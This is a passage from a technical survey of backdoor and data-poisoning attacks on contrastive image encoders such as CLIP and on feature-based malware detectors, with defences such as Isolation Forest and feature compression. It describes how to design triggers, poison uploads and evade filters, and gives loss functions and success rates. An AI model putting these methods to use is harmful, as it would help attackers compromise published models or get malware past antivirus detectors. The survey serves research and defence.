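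A caption works much like a label, and an attacker can falsify it. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) added a patch to various pictures and paired them with captions containing the name of the target class. Training could match these pairs by changing the text encoder instead of the image encoder, which would not help the attack. Carlini and Terzis therefore used many different captions, so that changing the patched pictures' features was easier than changing the features of every caption.

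They trained CLIP models on Conceptual Captions, which contains three million captioned pictures. With 300 poisoned pairs, or 0.01% of the training set, the backdoor attack succeeded against zero-shot classifiers 50% of the time. In the backdoored encoder, two pictures with the patch typically had a similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.1 for ordinary pictures. Poisoning aimed at one chosen picture succeeded in 40% of cases with only three poisoned pairs.

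Whether an encoder's backdoor works can depend on how someone uses the encoder. In some cases, the backdoor worked on the zero-shot classifier but not on a linear classifier trained on the encoder's features. Carlini and Terzis leave the reason open. Perhaps the linear classifier relies less on the features that the trigger changes, because it learns from clean labelled pictures.

The attacks need very different shares of the training data:

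| Attack | Training set | Poisoned samples | Poisoning rate | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch on one category | ImageNet-100 | 650 | 0.5% | 9% to 29% |
| Patch on one category | ImageNet-1K | 1,300 | 0.1% | 2% |
| CTRL | CIFAR-10 | 500 | 1% | 62% to 85% |
| Patch with false captions | Conceptual Captions | 300 | 0.01% | 50% |

The number of poisoned samples varies much less than the poisoning rate, similar to the near-constant number Souly and colleagues found for language models. But the number alone does not determine success, since the ImageNet-1K attack used twice as many poisoned pictures as the ImageNet-100 attack and had a lower ASR. Carlini and Terzis's poisoning rate was probably low largely because the captions connect the trigger directly to the target's name.

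### Publishing a backdoored encoder

An attacker who supplies the encoder itself does not have to rely on someone else's training. In BadEncoder, Jia and colleagues start from a clean encoder f and adjust it until it becomes a backdoored one, f'. The attacker needs some unlabelled pictures x and at least one reference picture r of the target class, such as a photograph of a truck from the internet. Write T(x) for x with the trigger added. For one target and one reference picture, the attacker minimises

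L0 + λ1 L1 + λ2 L2

where

L0 = −average of sim(f'(T(x)), f'(r))
L1 = −sim(f'(r), f(r))
L2 = −average of sim(f'(x), f(x))

L0 moves the features of triggered pictures towards those of the reference picture. L1 keeps the reference picture's features unchanged, so that a later classifier still recognises the picture as a truck. L2 does the same for ordinary pictures, which preserves clean accuracy.

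In a test on ten kinds of object, the ASR was 99.7% with all three terms, 59.2% without L1 and 9.5% without L0. Without L2, clean accuracy fell from 76% to 50% and the ASR fell to 9.1%, because the classifier no longer recognised the reference picture.

The next table shows attacks on three tasks with an encoder trained on CIFAR-10. The victim keeps the encoder unchanged and trains a small classifier on clean data that the attacker never sees. The ASR calculation again includes pictures from the target class.

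| Later task | Clean accuracy without / with backdoor | ASR without backdoor | ASR with backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects (STL-10) | 76.1% / 76.2% | 10.4% | 99.7% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 81.8% / 82.3% | 2.8% | 98.6% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 58.5% / 69.3% | 37.5% | 99.1% |

The starting rate for house numbers is high because the target, the digit one, is also the most common class. Jia and colleagues suspect that clean accuracy rose because their extra training happened to improve the features for these cluttered pictures. One encoder could also carry backdoors for all three tasks at once, each with its own trigger and an ASR between 93% and 100%.

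The attack also worked on large published encoders. For CLIP, the attacker used only the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures, a tiny set compared with CLIP's own training data. The ASR was above 99% on all three tasks, for both zero-shot classifiers and classifiers trained on labelled examples. But the zero-shot result for house numbers means little, because a clean CLIP model was only 12% accurate on them.

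The ASR depends heavily on the reference picture. Three photographs of trucks, used one at a time, gave ASRs of 99.7%, 11.6% and 0.2%, because the victim's classifier recognised only one of them as a truck. Using all three together gave 99.2%, so an attacker can easily guard against a bad choice. Unlabelled pictures that resemble the encoder's training data help but are not essential, since the ASR was still between 85% and 98% with 10,000 photographs of food.

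These victims never changed the encoder, so the results do not show whether BadEncoder's backdoor survives fine-tuning. Retraining the whole network on clean labels lowered CTRL's ASR on CIFAR-10 from 86% to 72%, which suggests that fine-tuning alone may not remove an encoder's backdoor.

### BadBone and prompt learning

Prompt learning adapts a model without changing its weights. For pictures, the user trains a border of pixels, called a visual prompt, and adds it to every input. The model then gives useful answers on a new task. If g adds the border, f is the unchanged model (the backbone) and h translates the old labels into new ones, the answer for picture x is

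h(f(g(x)))

In *BadBone*, Yang, Wen and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in the backbone that is meant to work only after this adaptation. They used classifiers trained on labelled ImageNet pictures, not self-supervised encoders, and left CLIP to future work. As with BadEncoder, though, the victim downloads a finished model and builds on it.

The attacker has to anticipate a prompt that the victim has not yet trained. Yang and colleagues therefore alternated between training their own prompt, as the victim would, and adjusting the backbone's weights with that prompt held fixed. They adjusted the weights using triggered pictures with the target label, clean pictures from the new task and pictures from ImageNet, and found that two rounds of both steps were enough.

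The victim then trains a new prompt on clean data. After a ResNet50 network was adapted to CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was 98.7%, compared with 12.4% for a clean backbone. Before adaptation, it was 0.10%, the same as for a clean model.

That figure comes from a different task, in which Yang and colleagues added the trigger to ImageNet pictures and counted how often the backbone chose one particular class out of 1,000. Even a perfect classifier would score 0.10% on this measure. The trigger evidently has no effect on ImageNet pictures without a prompt. Testing it on CIFAR-10 pictures without a prompt would have shown more clearly that the backdoor needs the prompt.

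Two identical error rates in the same test may also be a mistake. Yang and colleagues report that the clean and backdoored ResNet50 both misclassified 24.16% of ImageNet pictures with the trigger. But the backdoored one misclassified about 28% of pictures without the trigger, and a trigger should not make a model more accurate.

A careful customer might also notice the change in accuracy. The backdoored ResNet50 scored 72.0% on ImageNet, compared with the original's published 76.2%. After adaptation to CIFAR-10, it was 91.0% accurate on clean pictures, compared with 51.6% for a clean backbone. It did better because the attacker had already trained it on such pictures, but many customers would be pleased with the improvement rather than suspicious of it.

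The attacker needs to know roughly what the victim's task will be. When Yang and colleagues prepared a backbone with STL-10 pictures, which resemble CIFAR-10, the ASR on CIFAR-10 was 97.6%. When they used photographs of faces, the ASR was still 79.3%, but clean accuracy was 11.5%, so the victim would have discarded the model. The attack also requires the victim to follow the provider's instructions for translating labels. According to a June 2026 news report, Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model*, researchers have no record of BadBone in deployed systems.

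### Scanning and repairing a downloaded model

Jia and colleagues and Yang and colleagues tested seven defences between them. The scanners were Neural Cleanse; ABS, which looks for individual neurons that can force a label; and MNTD, which is trained on hundreds of clean models and hundreds of backdoored ones to tell the two apart. PatchGuard limits how much a small patch can influence the answer. The other three are meant to repair the model.

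| Defence | Against BadEncoder | Against BadBone on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Missed all three classifiers | Missed all six models |
| ABS | Not tested | Missed all six models |
| MNTD | No better than guessing | Caught both models of the largest type, mostly missed the other four |
| PatchGuard | ASR fell to between 46% and 60% | Not tested |
| NAD | Not tested | ASR still 99% for ResNet50 |
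| CLP | Not tested | Removed the backdoor |
| D-BR | Not tested | Backdoor remained, accuracy fell to 14% |

Yang and colleagues attribute most of BadBone's success against these defences to its dormancy, and Help Net Security repeats this explanation. But dormancy does not explain why the three scanners failed, because the team ran them on models that already had the prompt, when the backdoor was active. The customer therefore cannot rely on these scanners even after adapting the model. Dormancy could still help to explain why NAD and D-BR failed, as both worked on the backbone alone.

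CLP probably deserves more credit than they give it. They count it as a failure because the repaired model was only 52.1% accurate on CIFAR-10, down from 77.5%. But a clean backbone of the same type reached only 54.1%. CLP removed the backdoor along with the extra accuracy that came with it, leaving the customer about as well off as with a clean model. The result is promising, but CLP was tested on only one model here, so it is not yet a dependable defence.

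### Defences against poisoned pictures

In *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2023) found that poisoned pictures often do not stand out during contrastive learning, although many defences rely on them doing so. In supervised training, the loss fell much faster on poisoned pictures than on clean ones, and the poisoned pictures formed a separate group in feature space. In contrastive learning, the two losses fell at a similar pace, and the poisoned pictures overlapped with clean pictures of the target class.

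Tests on CTRL show the effect of this overlap. One detector, SCAn, looks for unusual groups of features. With a false-positive rate of 0.5%, it caught 97% of pictures with a patch trigger in a supervised model, 63% with CTRL's trigger in a supervised model, and 28% with CTRL's trigger in a contrastive model. CTRL's faint pattern therefore explains part of the drop, and contrastive learning explains the rest. Activation clustering also failed to identify the target class, even though the experimenters supplied the labels it needs.

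Adding random noise to the training pictures worked better. Enough noise lowered CTRL's ASR to 16% and reduced clean accuracy by only 2.1 points. However, somewhat weaker noise left the ASR high, and a developer who does not know the trigger cannot easily tell how much is enough.

A developer with some trusted pictures can also train a new encoder to imitate the backdoored one. Saha and colleagues did this with a method that makes the new encoder reproduce the similarities between clean pictures. The new encoder never sees the trigger, so it has no reason to learn what the old one does with it. Starting from a MoCo v2 encoder with 1% of its training set poisoned, they lowered the ASR from about 34% to below 1%. Clean accuracy depended on how much trusted data they used:

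| Trusted data, as a share of ImageNet-100 | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None (backdoored encoder) | 50.1% | 34.0% |
| 25% | 44.6% | 0.8% |
| 10% | 38.3% | 0.9% |
| 5% | 32.1% | 1.1% |

The trusted pictures need no labels, but a quarter of the original training set is a lot of pictures to check by hand.

### Defences for image-text models

*Assimilation Matters* (2025) reports that Neural Cleanse and ABS, two scanners for ordinary classifiers, do not generalise to models like CLIP. It also points out that some methods for catching triggered inputs need examples of such inputs in advance, which a real defender rarely has. Its own method examines the finished model for backdoors in the text encoder, whereas most of the work described above concerns the image encoder.

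Other recent defences differ mainly in what the user can access. *Robust Defense Strategies for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) fine-tunes CLIP to counter visible and invisible triggers, which requires access to the model's weights. *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (2026) is meant for users who have neither the weights nor clean data for checking the encoder.

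*CLIP-Inspector* (2026) covers the case of a customer who pays someone else to adapt CLIP through prompt learning. Unlike in BadBone, the attacker leaves both encoders intact and plants the backdoor during the adaptation, so inspecting the original encoders would not reveal it. The method tries to reconstruct a trigger for each class, using pictures unrelated to the customer's task, to determine whether the adapted model has a backdoor and which class is the target. A customer who downloads CLIP from an unknown source and outsources its adaptation would need to check for both kinds of attack.

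## Malware detectors trained on file features

Antivirus companies usually train their own malware detectors, so an attacker cannot use the approach of BadEncoder and BadBone, in which the attacker supplies a finished model. But these companies get much of their training data from files that strangers upload. Severi, Meyer and colleagues showed in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (2021) how an attacker could use such uploads to plant a backdoor that makes a detector label malware as benign.

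### How training files get their labels

According to Severi and colleagues, a good detector needs tens to hundreds of millions of labelled files. Harmless programs are especially hard to cover because they include many versions of popular software, as well as programs that companies write only for their own use. Security companies therefore rely on platforms such as VirusTotal, where anyone can upload a file and dozens of antivirus engines scan it.

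VirusTotal leaves users to choose their own rule for deciding whether a file is malicious. According to *Towards Accurate Labeling of Android Apps for Reliable Malware Detection* (2020), the rule is typically a minimum number of engines that must flag the file. In EMBER, the dataset of Windows programs behind most of the experiments below, a file counts as benign if no engine flagged it and as malicious if about 40 or more did.

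An attacker can upload any file but cannot control how antivirus engines label it, so a dirty-label attack would need malware that every engine misses. Severi and colleagues therefore studied a clean-label attack, in which the attacker uploads harmless programs containing the trigger. The engines correctly label these harmless, and a detector trained on them may learn to associate the trigger with harmless programs. The attacker later adds the same trigger to malware. In *RAMP*, Xin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) still consider the clean-label attack the realistic case, because antivirus platforms check labels strictly.

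False labels would make the attack much easier. In *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, Košťál and Jureček (2026) took malware already altered to evade detection and added it to a training set, labelled "benign". It made up only 0.5% of the data, but the share of such malware that got past the retrained detector rose from 26.1% to 92.8%.

Attackers have some influence over labels, but mostly to make harmless files look malicious, whereas a backdoor attacker needs a "benign" label. In *Trust Under Siege*, Lan, Demetrio and colleagues (2025) put small files that antivirus engines recognise as malicious into harmless Android apps, without changing what the apps did. They uploaded 160 of these apps to VirusTotal, and all were flagged, by an average of 13 out of 62 engines. None of the 20,284 apps they had only repackaged were flagged. Someone could use this trick to damage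 a competitor's reputation.

### Features and working files

The detectors in this section examine a file without running it. They convert the file into a fixed-length list of numbers, called features, which is the classifier's only input. The EMBER dataset contains 2,351 features for each of 1.1 million Windows programs, including the file's size, the functions it imports from other software and how often each byte value occurs. Severi and colleagues trained detectors on EMBER's 600,000 labelled training files, half of them malicious, and tested them on another 200,000.

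Researchers call the set of possible number lists the feature space and the set of real files the problem space. An experimenter working in feature space can change any number directly, but an attacker has to build a program that produces those numbers and still runs. An attack that works in feature space may therefore be impossible to carry out with real files.

Severi and colleagues attacked two classifiers: LightGBM, which adds up the outputs of 100 decision trees, and EmberNN, a four-layer neural network. Both were about 99% accurate on clean files.

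### SHAP values

To find features that would make a good trigger, Severi and colleagues used SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), a method for estimating how much each feature contributed to a classifier's answer. It comes from game theory, where a Shapley value divides a team's winnings by averaging what each player adds to different groups of teammates. If p is the probability that a file is malware according to the classifier, SHAP splits the log-odds into a baseline φ₀ and one contribution for each of the M features:

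log(p / (1 − p)) = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_M

A positive contribution makes a "malware" classification more likely, and a negative one makes "benign" more likely. Suppose the baseline is 0 and three features contribute +2.0, +0.7 and −0.5. The total is 2.2, which corresponds to a 90% probability of malware. Without the first feature's contribution, the total would be 0.2 and the probability 55%.

These values are for a single file, so Severi and colleagues added them up over the whole dataset. The sum of the absolute values measures a feature's overall influence, and the sum of the signed values shows which label the feature usually pushes the model towards.

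### Rare or common values

The attacker must also choose a value for each selected feature. Severi and colleagues compared three strategies, all of which used only values that the feature already had in some benign file.

The rare-value strategy sets each of the most influential features to its least common value in the data. Hardly any clean files have these values, so a classifier can learn to associate them with the attacker's chosen label with almost no loss of accuracy on clean files, as in Manoj and Blum's proof.

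The low-influence strategy starts from the same features but looks for values that are fairly common and have little pull towards either label. It picks the value with the smallest score

1/c + sum of |φ| over the c files that have the value

The first term favours common values, but the second grows with the number of files that have the value, so the chosen value may still be rare. For example, if the contributions average 0.01, the score is 1/c + 0.01c, which is smallest when c is 10, or ten files out of 600,000.

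The combined strategy is designed to make the trigger look natural. It picks the feature that pushes the classifier most strongly towards "benign", gives it a value common among benign files, and sets aside every file without that value. It then repeats these steps on the remaining files, so the final combination of values exists in real programs. Even with 32 features, hundreds or thousands of clean files contained the whole trigger. Under the other two strategies, no clean file matched the trigger once it included three or four features.

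### Results on Windows programs

Severi and colleagues reported the share of triggered malware that the backdoored model still detected, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. They counted only malware that the clean model had detected before they added the trigger. The attack success rate (ASR) is 100% minus their figure. The table gives their figure for LightGBM with an eight-feature trigger, averaged over five runs.

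| Poisoned files (share of training set) | Rare values | Low-influence values | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 (0.25%) | 32.0% | 30.9% | 49.5% |
| 3,000 (0.5%) | 20.6% | 10.1% | 37.3% |
| 6,000 (1%) | 14.9% | 2.8% | 23.7% |
| 12,000 (2%) | 1.9% | 0.04% | 17.8% |

Clean accuracy stayed at about 98.6%, and the share of benign files wrongly flagged hardly changed. With 16 features and 1% of the training set poisoned, all three strategies cut the detection rate below 0.2%.

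EmberNN was harder to attack. At the same poisoning rate, it still detected 36.8% of malware carrying a 16-feature low-influence trigger, and the attacker needed 128 features to bring this below 2%. With 16 features, the combined strategy lowered detection further, to 11.1%.

However, part of that success probably doesn't come from the backdoor. The combined strategy gives malware the feature values of typical benign programs, which could also fool a clean detector. Tian, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Sparsity Brings Vulnerabilities*, repeated the attack on a similar neural network and also tested the triggers on a clean network, trained without poisoned data. The clean network detected only 25.8% of malware with an eight-feature combined trigger and 19.3% with a 16-feature one, but it detected all the malware with triggers from the other two strategies. The combined strategy is therefore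 partly an evasion attack, like the biblical style in Shen and colleagues' tests.

### Triggers in working programs

All these results are in feature space. Severi and colleagues also worked in the problem space, writing a tool that adds a trigger to real Windows programs, but it could safely set only 17 of the 2,351 features. Most EMBER features are counts produced by hashing, in which a formula sorts items such as text strings into numbered bins. The formula is hard to reverse, so an attacker cannot easily produce a chosen set of counts. That left 35 features, and Severi and colleagues dropped those that change whenever another feature does.

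The attack was much weaker with these 17 features. When the attacker could query the LightGBM model but not look inside it, and poisoned 1% of the training set, the model still detected 44.6% of malware carrying the trigger. When the attacker had no access to the model and designed the trigger on a substitute, LightGBM detected 54.5% and EmberNN 56.8%. The weakest attacker also had only a fifth of the training data. Using the combined strategy, this attacker lowered detection by about 11 percentage points, or by 40 points with 4% of the training set poisoned.

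A detector that misses half of an attacker's malware has still failed badly, but the figure of under 3% depends on the attacker controlling features that nobody has yet shown how to set in a working program.

Severi and colleagues also checked whether the altered programs still worked. They took 100 benign and 100 malicious files, tried to add a trigger for each of the two models, and ran the altered files in a sandbox, an isolated environment that records what a program does. The tool failed on roughly a quarter to a third of the files, usually because they were already larger than the file size set by the trigger. All the benign programs it did alter still looked benign, and two commercial antivirus scanners also classified them as benign, so the poisoned files would probably keep their labels.

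Results were worse for the malware, with only 61% to 66% of the successfully altered files still behaving maliciously (47 files with one trigger and 44 with the other). Before alteration, the sandbox had recognised 93 of the 100 files as malicious. These failures need not stop an attack, because an attacker can test each file before releasing it and discard those that fail. But a trigger cannot be added to every piece of malware, contrary to the assumption behind the feature-space results.

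### PDF files and Android apps

For PDF files, Severi and colleagues used a random forest trained on Contagio, a collection of 10,000 documents with 135 features each. With a 30-feature trigger and a poisoning rate of 1.5%, the model still detected 21.1% of triggered malicious files on average. At lower poisoning rates, results varied a lot between runs. The trigger covered more than a fifth of the features, a far larger share than in the Windows attack.

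The Android dataset, Drebin, has over 545,000 yes-or-no features, each recording whether an app contains an item such as a permission request. To avoid breaking the apps, Severi and colleagues removed no features and added only those for the hardware and permissions that an app declares. They attacked a linear classifier, using a different model to choose the trigger. At a poisoning rate of 2%, the classifier still detected 42.9% of malware containing the trigger, and its accuracy on clean data fell by at most 0.03 points.

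The attack therefore works on several file types and kinds of classifier. But both of these versions needed a poisoning rate above 1% and a trigger larger than the eight features that were enough for LightGBM in feature space.

### Filtering out the poisoned files

A security company has the training files, so it can search them for poisoned ones. Severi and colleagues tested three filters, assuming that the company has some trusted data and knows that attackers target influential features. Each filter therefore used only the 32 most important features.

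Isolation Forest was the most successful. It repeatedly splits the files at random feature values and counts how many splits it takes to separate each file from the rest. Unusual files need fewer splits. The attacks in the table used the 17 editable features and 6,000 poisoned files.

| Model and trigger | Malware detected before filtering | Poisoned files removed | Benign files removed | Malware detected after filtering and retraining |
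|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM, rare values | 59.4% | 6,000 | 11,184 | 99.2% |
| LightGBM, low-influence values | 55.8% | 6,000 | 11,480 | 99.2% |
| LightGBM, combined | 83.2% | 204 | 8,927 | 83.7% |
| EmberNN, rare values | 41.0% | 6,000 | 14,512 | 99.99% |
| EmberNN, combined | 84.6% | 175 | 13,289 | 80.3% |

Isolation Forest removed every poisoned file with a rare-value or low-influence trigger, along with about 4% to 5% of the benign files. It missed nearly all the poisoned files with a combined trigger. But LightGBM still detected 83.2% of the malware carrying the combined trigger, so none of the attacks in these experiments was both effective and well hidden.

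The other filters were less useful. Spectral signatures caught at most 962 of the 6,000 poisoned files and removed about 45,000 benign ones. A clustering method caught up to 3,825 but removed more than 90,000 benign files each time.

Isolation Forest's success also depended on which features it was given. When Severi and colleagues ran it on all 2,351 features, it found only about 1% of the poisoned files. An attacker who expects a company to check the 32 most important features could build the trigger from less important ones, though this would presumably weaken the attack.

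### The trade-off on newer data

In *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors*, Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues (2026) tested whether an attacker has to choose between strength and stealth by keeping the trigger features fixed and changing only their values. They used the 2018 edition of EMBER and the 64-bit Windows programs in *EMBER2024* (2025), a successor with more than 3.2 million files in six formats. They trained LightGBM on a fifth of the labelled training files, poisoned 1% of that sample, and limited the trigger to features that earlier work considered safe to edit.

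They also varied which benign files the attacker poisons, choosing them either at random, as Severi and colleagues did, or because their features resemble those of malware. Like Turner and colleagues' distorted bird images, the files that resemble malware are harder to classify, so the classifier relies more on the trigger.

The next table includes two new ways to choose values. In one, the attacker prefers low-influence values that occur together in real benign files. In the other, the attacker uses the 95th-percentile value for each feature. The "caught" columns show the share of poisoned files that Isolation Forest flagged when the attacker used malware-like files.

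| Trigger values | 2018: ASR, random files | 2018: ASR, malware-like files | 2018: caught | 2024: ASR, random files | 2024: ASR, malware-like files | 2024: caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 77.7% | 97.9% | 100% | 15.7% | 99.1% | 100% |
| Low-influence | 69.7% | 98.9% | 99.7% | 15.4% | 99.0% | 100% |
| Combined | 46.9% | 86.9% | 0% | 7.2% | 72.3% | 2.6% |
| Low-influence, occurring together | 28.8% | 79.3% | 1.1% | 11.4% | 98.9% | 10.3% |
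| 95th percentile | 45.6% | 93.7% | 6.3% | 9.7% | 92.7% | 29.1% |

With randomly chosen files from 2018, the two strategies that Isolation Forest always catches have the highest ASRs, and the better-hidden ones have an ASR below 50%. On the newer data, random poisoning hardly works, whichever values are chosen. The reason is unclear, but some of the earlier results may not carry over to current files.

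When the poisoned files are malware-like, there is almost no trade-off between attack success and avoiding detection. On the 2024 data, triggers made of low-influence values that occur together have an attack success rate of 98.9%, about as high as any other strategy, and Isolation Forest catches only a tenth of the poisoned files. Spectral signatures and clustering gave similar results. For an attacker, the choice of files to poison seems to matter more than the choice of values.

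Utomo and colleagues counted only triggered malware that a clean model still detects, so these ASRs exclude the evasion effect that complicates the earlier results for the combined strategy. They ran each experiment three times, and some results varied widely. The ASR of 79.3%, for example, has a standard deviation of 19 points. They tested only LightGBM and worked entirely in feature space, so nobody has checked whether real programs could carry these triggers. They also measured the ASR without first removing the files that Isolation Forest caught. Removing them would make little difference when Isolation Forest catches 1% of the poisoned files, but when the trigger uses rare values, a company that filters its data would probably stop the attack completely.

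Xin and colleagues point out that to find benign files that resemble malware, the attacker must also know which features the detector uses and have suitable benign files. An attacker who wants to protect one particular piece of malware can compare benign files directly with it. Shapira, Rosenberg and Shabtai (2020), in *Being Single Has Benefits. Instance Poisoning to Deceive Malware Classifiers*, used this approach on EMBER and lowered detection of the chosen malware from 99.23% to as little as 0%, depending on how much they poisoned.

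### Why sparse features help attackers

Tian and colleagues argue that malware detectors are vulnerable because of gaps in their feature space. A feature that counts something in a file can run into the tens of thousands, but it is close to zero for nearly all files. The classifier sees so few files with higher counts that an attacker can determine how it classifies them. Images have smaller gaps because a pixel's brightness has a limited range and photographs use most of it.

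They combined this idea with a careful choice of benign files, preferring those unlike other benign files. They measured how unusual a file is with a p-value, the share of benign files that are at least as unusual. A file with a p-value of 0.01 is more unusual than about 99% of benign files.

To find sparse features, they divided each feature's range into five parts and computed the variation ratio

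VR = 1 − f/N

where N is the number of files and f is the number in the fullest part. If 990 of 1,000 files fall in one part, the ratio is 0.01 and the other four parts are almost empty. The attacker uses features with low ratios and takes a value from the emptiest part, as long as some real benign file has it.

The table shows how much malware a neural network trained on EMBER still detected when the malware carried a 16-feature trigger. The attacker poisoned 30 files, or 0.005% of the training set. "Similar to malware" is Shapira and colleagues' method for choosing which files to poison.

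| Trigger | No poisoning | 30 files similar to malware | 30 unusual benign files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare values | 100% | 42.5% | 3.3% |
| Low-influence values | 100% | 48.5% | 5.9% |
| Combined | 19.3% | 28.7% | 21.7% |
| Sparse features | 100% | 0.03% | 0.01% |

The sparse-feature trigger worked almost perfectly with either choice of files. Choosing unusual benign files made the rare-value and low-influence triggers far stronger. The combined trigger did slightly worse with 30 poisoned files than with none, which is further evidence that it works mainly by evasion against this network.

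The attack remained strong under more realistic conditions, in which the attacker used only 16 features that a tool can edit in real programs and designed the attack on files outside the victim's training set. With 30 poisoned files, the neural network detected just 0.02% of triggered malware. In a sandbox test of 100 benign and 100 malicious programs, 88 of the benign files still worked after alteration and 81 of the malicious ones still behaved maliciously, compared with 89 before alteration. Tian and colleagues attribute the improvement on Severi and colleagues' results to not having to enlarge files to a set size.

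But the attack transferred poorly to LightGBM, even with thousands of poisoned files. Tian and colleagues put this down to the if-then rules in decision trees. A neural network multiplies each input by a weight, so when an input is extreme, a small change in its weight can change the network's answer. A tree only checks whether the input is above or below a threshold, so a value far above it has the same effect as one just above it. This probably explains most of the difference, and it means that a result of almost 0% against a neural network is weak evidence of how the attack would work against a company that uses trees.

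### When more poison weakens the attack

Tian and colleagues varied the number of poisoned files, from one to 10,000, and how unusual they were. A single very unusual file was enough to reduce the neural network's detection rate to 0%. When the files were typical benign programs, adding more of them weakened the attack. The network could already label these files correctly without the trigger, and a large number of them seems to stop it from giving the trigger much weight.

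Severi and colleagues' results for EmberNN fit this explanation. They chose which files to poison at random, so most were presumably typical. With a 16-feature low-influence trigger, the network detected 21.0% of malware after they poisoned 3,000 files, but 53.8% after 12,000. LightGBM showed no such effect. A limit on how many files each user may upload would therefore not protect a neural network from an attacker who chooses files well.

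### Closing the gaps

So few poisoned files are also hard to find. Isolation Forest removed none of Tian and colleagues' 30 poisoned files but removed 6,839 benign ones. It succeeded in the earlier experiments, but there it looked only at the 32 most important features, so the results do not necessarily conflict. Tian and colleagues ran it with default settings, and they choose trigger features for their sparseness rather than their importance, so a company that checked only important features might still miss them. Activation clustering found two of the 30 files. Training with DP-SGD, which limits each file's influence on the model and adds random noise, defeated the backdoor but lowered clean accuracy from 99.3% to about 86%.

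Tian and colleagues therefore proposed removing the sparse regions before training. They first cap extreme values. If the middle half of all files have a feature value between Q1 and Q3, the permitted range is

from Q1 − 3(Q3 − Q1) to Q3 + 3(Q3 − Q1)

For instance, if Q1 is 2 and Q3 is 4, a value of 60 becomes 10. If any part of the range still holds too few files, they then merge it with a neighbouring part. The best results came from merging parts with less than 8% of the files.

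After this change, a few dozen poisoned files had no effect on the neural network, even when the attacker knew about the defence and designed the trigger for the compressed data. An attacker who poisoned 2,000 files could still lower detection to 41.5%. Clean accuracy fell only slightly, to 99.2%, but the share of benign files wrongly flagged rose from 0.48% to 0.74%, which matters to a company whose customers run millions of harmless programs.

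Compression also made another defence, Neural Cleanse, more effective. It had found none of the 16 trigger features before compression, but afterwards it identified six, along with three wrong ones. When Tian and colleagues added these nine features to known malware and trained the network further on these samples, detection of triggered malware rose to 97.4%.

Android detectors are harder to protect in this way because their yes-or-no features have no range to compress. Tian and colleagues instead dropped every feature that occurred in fewer than 1% of the apps. With 300 poisoned apps, the network still detected only 4.3% of malware containing the trigger. Neural Cleanse and further training again raised this to 96.7%.

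## Malware detectors: selective backdoors, raw bytes and retraining

Severi and colleagues' backdoor makes a detector miss any malware that carries the trigger, whoever wrote it. But a malware author has little reason to protect other people's malware. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Jigsaw Puzzle*, suspected that doing so also makes the backdoor easier to find. They designed a backdoor that protects only one malware family (a group of related malicious programs).

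### Protecting one family

The attacker uploads harmless Android apps that contain the trigger, as in Severi and colleagues' clean-label attack. Once the detector has trained on them, the attacker's own malware should pass as benign if it carries the trigger. The detector should still classify other malware with the trigger as malicious and benign apps with the trigger as benign.

The poisoned apps are all benign, so the detector never sees the trigger on malware during training. The selectivity has to come from the choice of trigger, which should work only in combination with features that the family's members already share. Yang and colleagues compare the two to matching pieces of a jigsaw. The attacker looks for the trigger that minimises

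λ1 L_own + λ2 L_other + λ3 L_benign + λ4 × (number of features in the trigger)

Each L is the detector's loss on one group of apps with the trigger added, measured against the label the attacker wants for that group. Yang and colleagues made λ1 five times as large as λ2 and λ3, because an attacker can tolerate accidentally protecting someone else's malware. The attacker needs a backdoored detector to compute these losses and a trigger to train that detector, so they alternate between improving the trigger and retraining a practice detector, much as in BadBone.

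Yang and colleagues used 149,534 Android apps, of which 14,775 were malware from 400 families. The detector was a small neural network that took 10,000 yes-or-no features as input. They poisoned 100 benign apps, or 0.1% of the training set, and counted only malware that a clean detector catches. The table shows six of the ten families in the version published in 2023.

| Family | Apps in family | ASR on the family | ASR on other malware |
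|---|---|---|---|
| Mobisec | 48 | 97.9% | 23.4% |
| Cussul | 117 | 91.6% | 66.3% |
| Tencentprotect | 142 | 95.4% | 50.0% |
| Leadbolt | 210 | 92.7% | 8.7% |
| Airpush | 1,021 | 74.2% | 12.3% |
| Kuguo | 2,845 | 96.8% | 41.2% |

The detector wrongly flagged fewer than 0.1% of benign apps with the trigger. Its F1 score on clean apps was 0.926 without the backdoor and between 0.912 and 0.928 with it.

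The backdoor was much more selective for some families than for others. The Leadbolt trigger protected few other apps, but the Cussul trigger protected two thirds of all other malware. Yang and colleagues found that Cussul and Tencentprotect apps have much in common with other malware, so it's hard to make a trigger that protects only them. Airpush apps contain so many suspicious features that a small trigger often fails to outweigh them. Changing the λ weights raised the ASR to 90.8% on Airpush, but also to 42.3% on other malware.

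These results are for an attacker who knows the detector's training data and design. When the attacker had only a tenth of the training data, the ASR was still 95.0% for Mobisec but fell to 75.0% for Leadbolt and 49.4% for Tencentprotect. Yang and colleagues report that when they transferred the attack to a different type of classifier, a support vector machine, the ASR was still 92.2% for Mobisec but fell to 20.2% for Leadbolt and 12.6% for Tencentprotect. Poisoning 0.5% of the training set instead of 0.1% raised all three above 75%.

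The detector's training data may also include the attacker's older malware. When Yang and colleagues included about two thirds of the family's apps, correctly labelled as malicious, the ASR was still at least 88% for the three families they tested. They also found that a trigger could keep working on new variants of a family for several years.

### From features to working apps

Yang and colleagues built triggers for Android apps by adding pieces of working code from benign apps. They found suitable code for 2,171 of the 10,000 features, which gave them more choice than the 17 features that Severi and colleagues could safely edit. The added code usually brings other features with it, so the final trigger is often larger than the attacker intended.

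In this more realistic version, the ASR was 92.5% for Mobisec, 79.1% for Leadbolt and 92.0% for Tencentprotect. The Mobisec and Tencentprotect rates are close to the feature-space results, whereas Severi and colleagues' attack became much weaker when they limited it to editable features. Yang and colleagues ran the altered malware in Android emulators and report that it still worked.

### Recognising a backdoored detector

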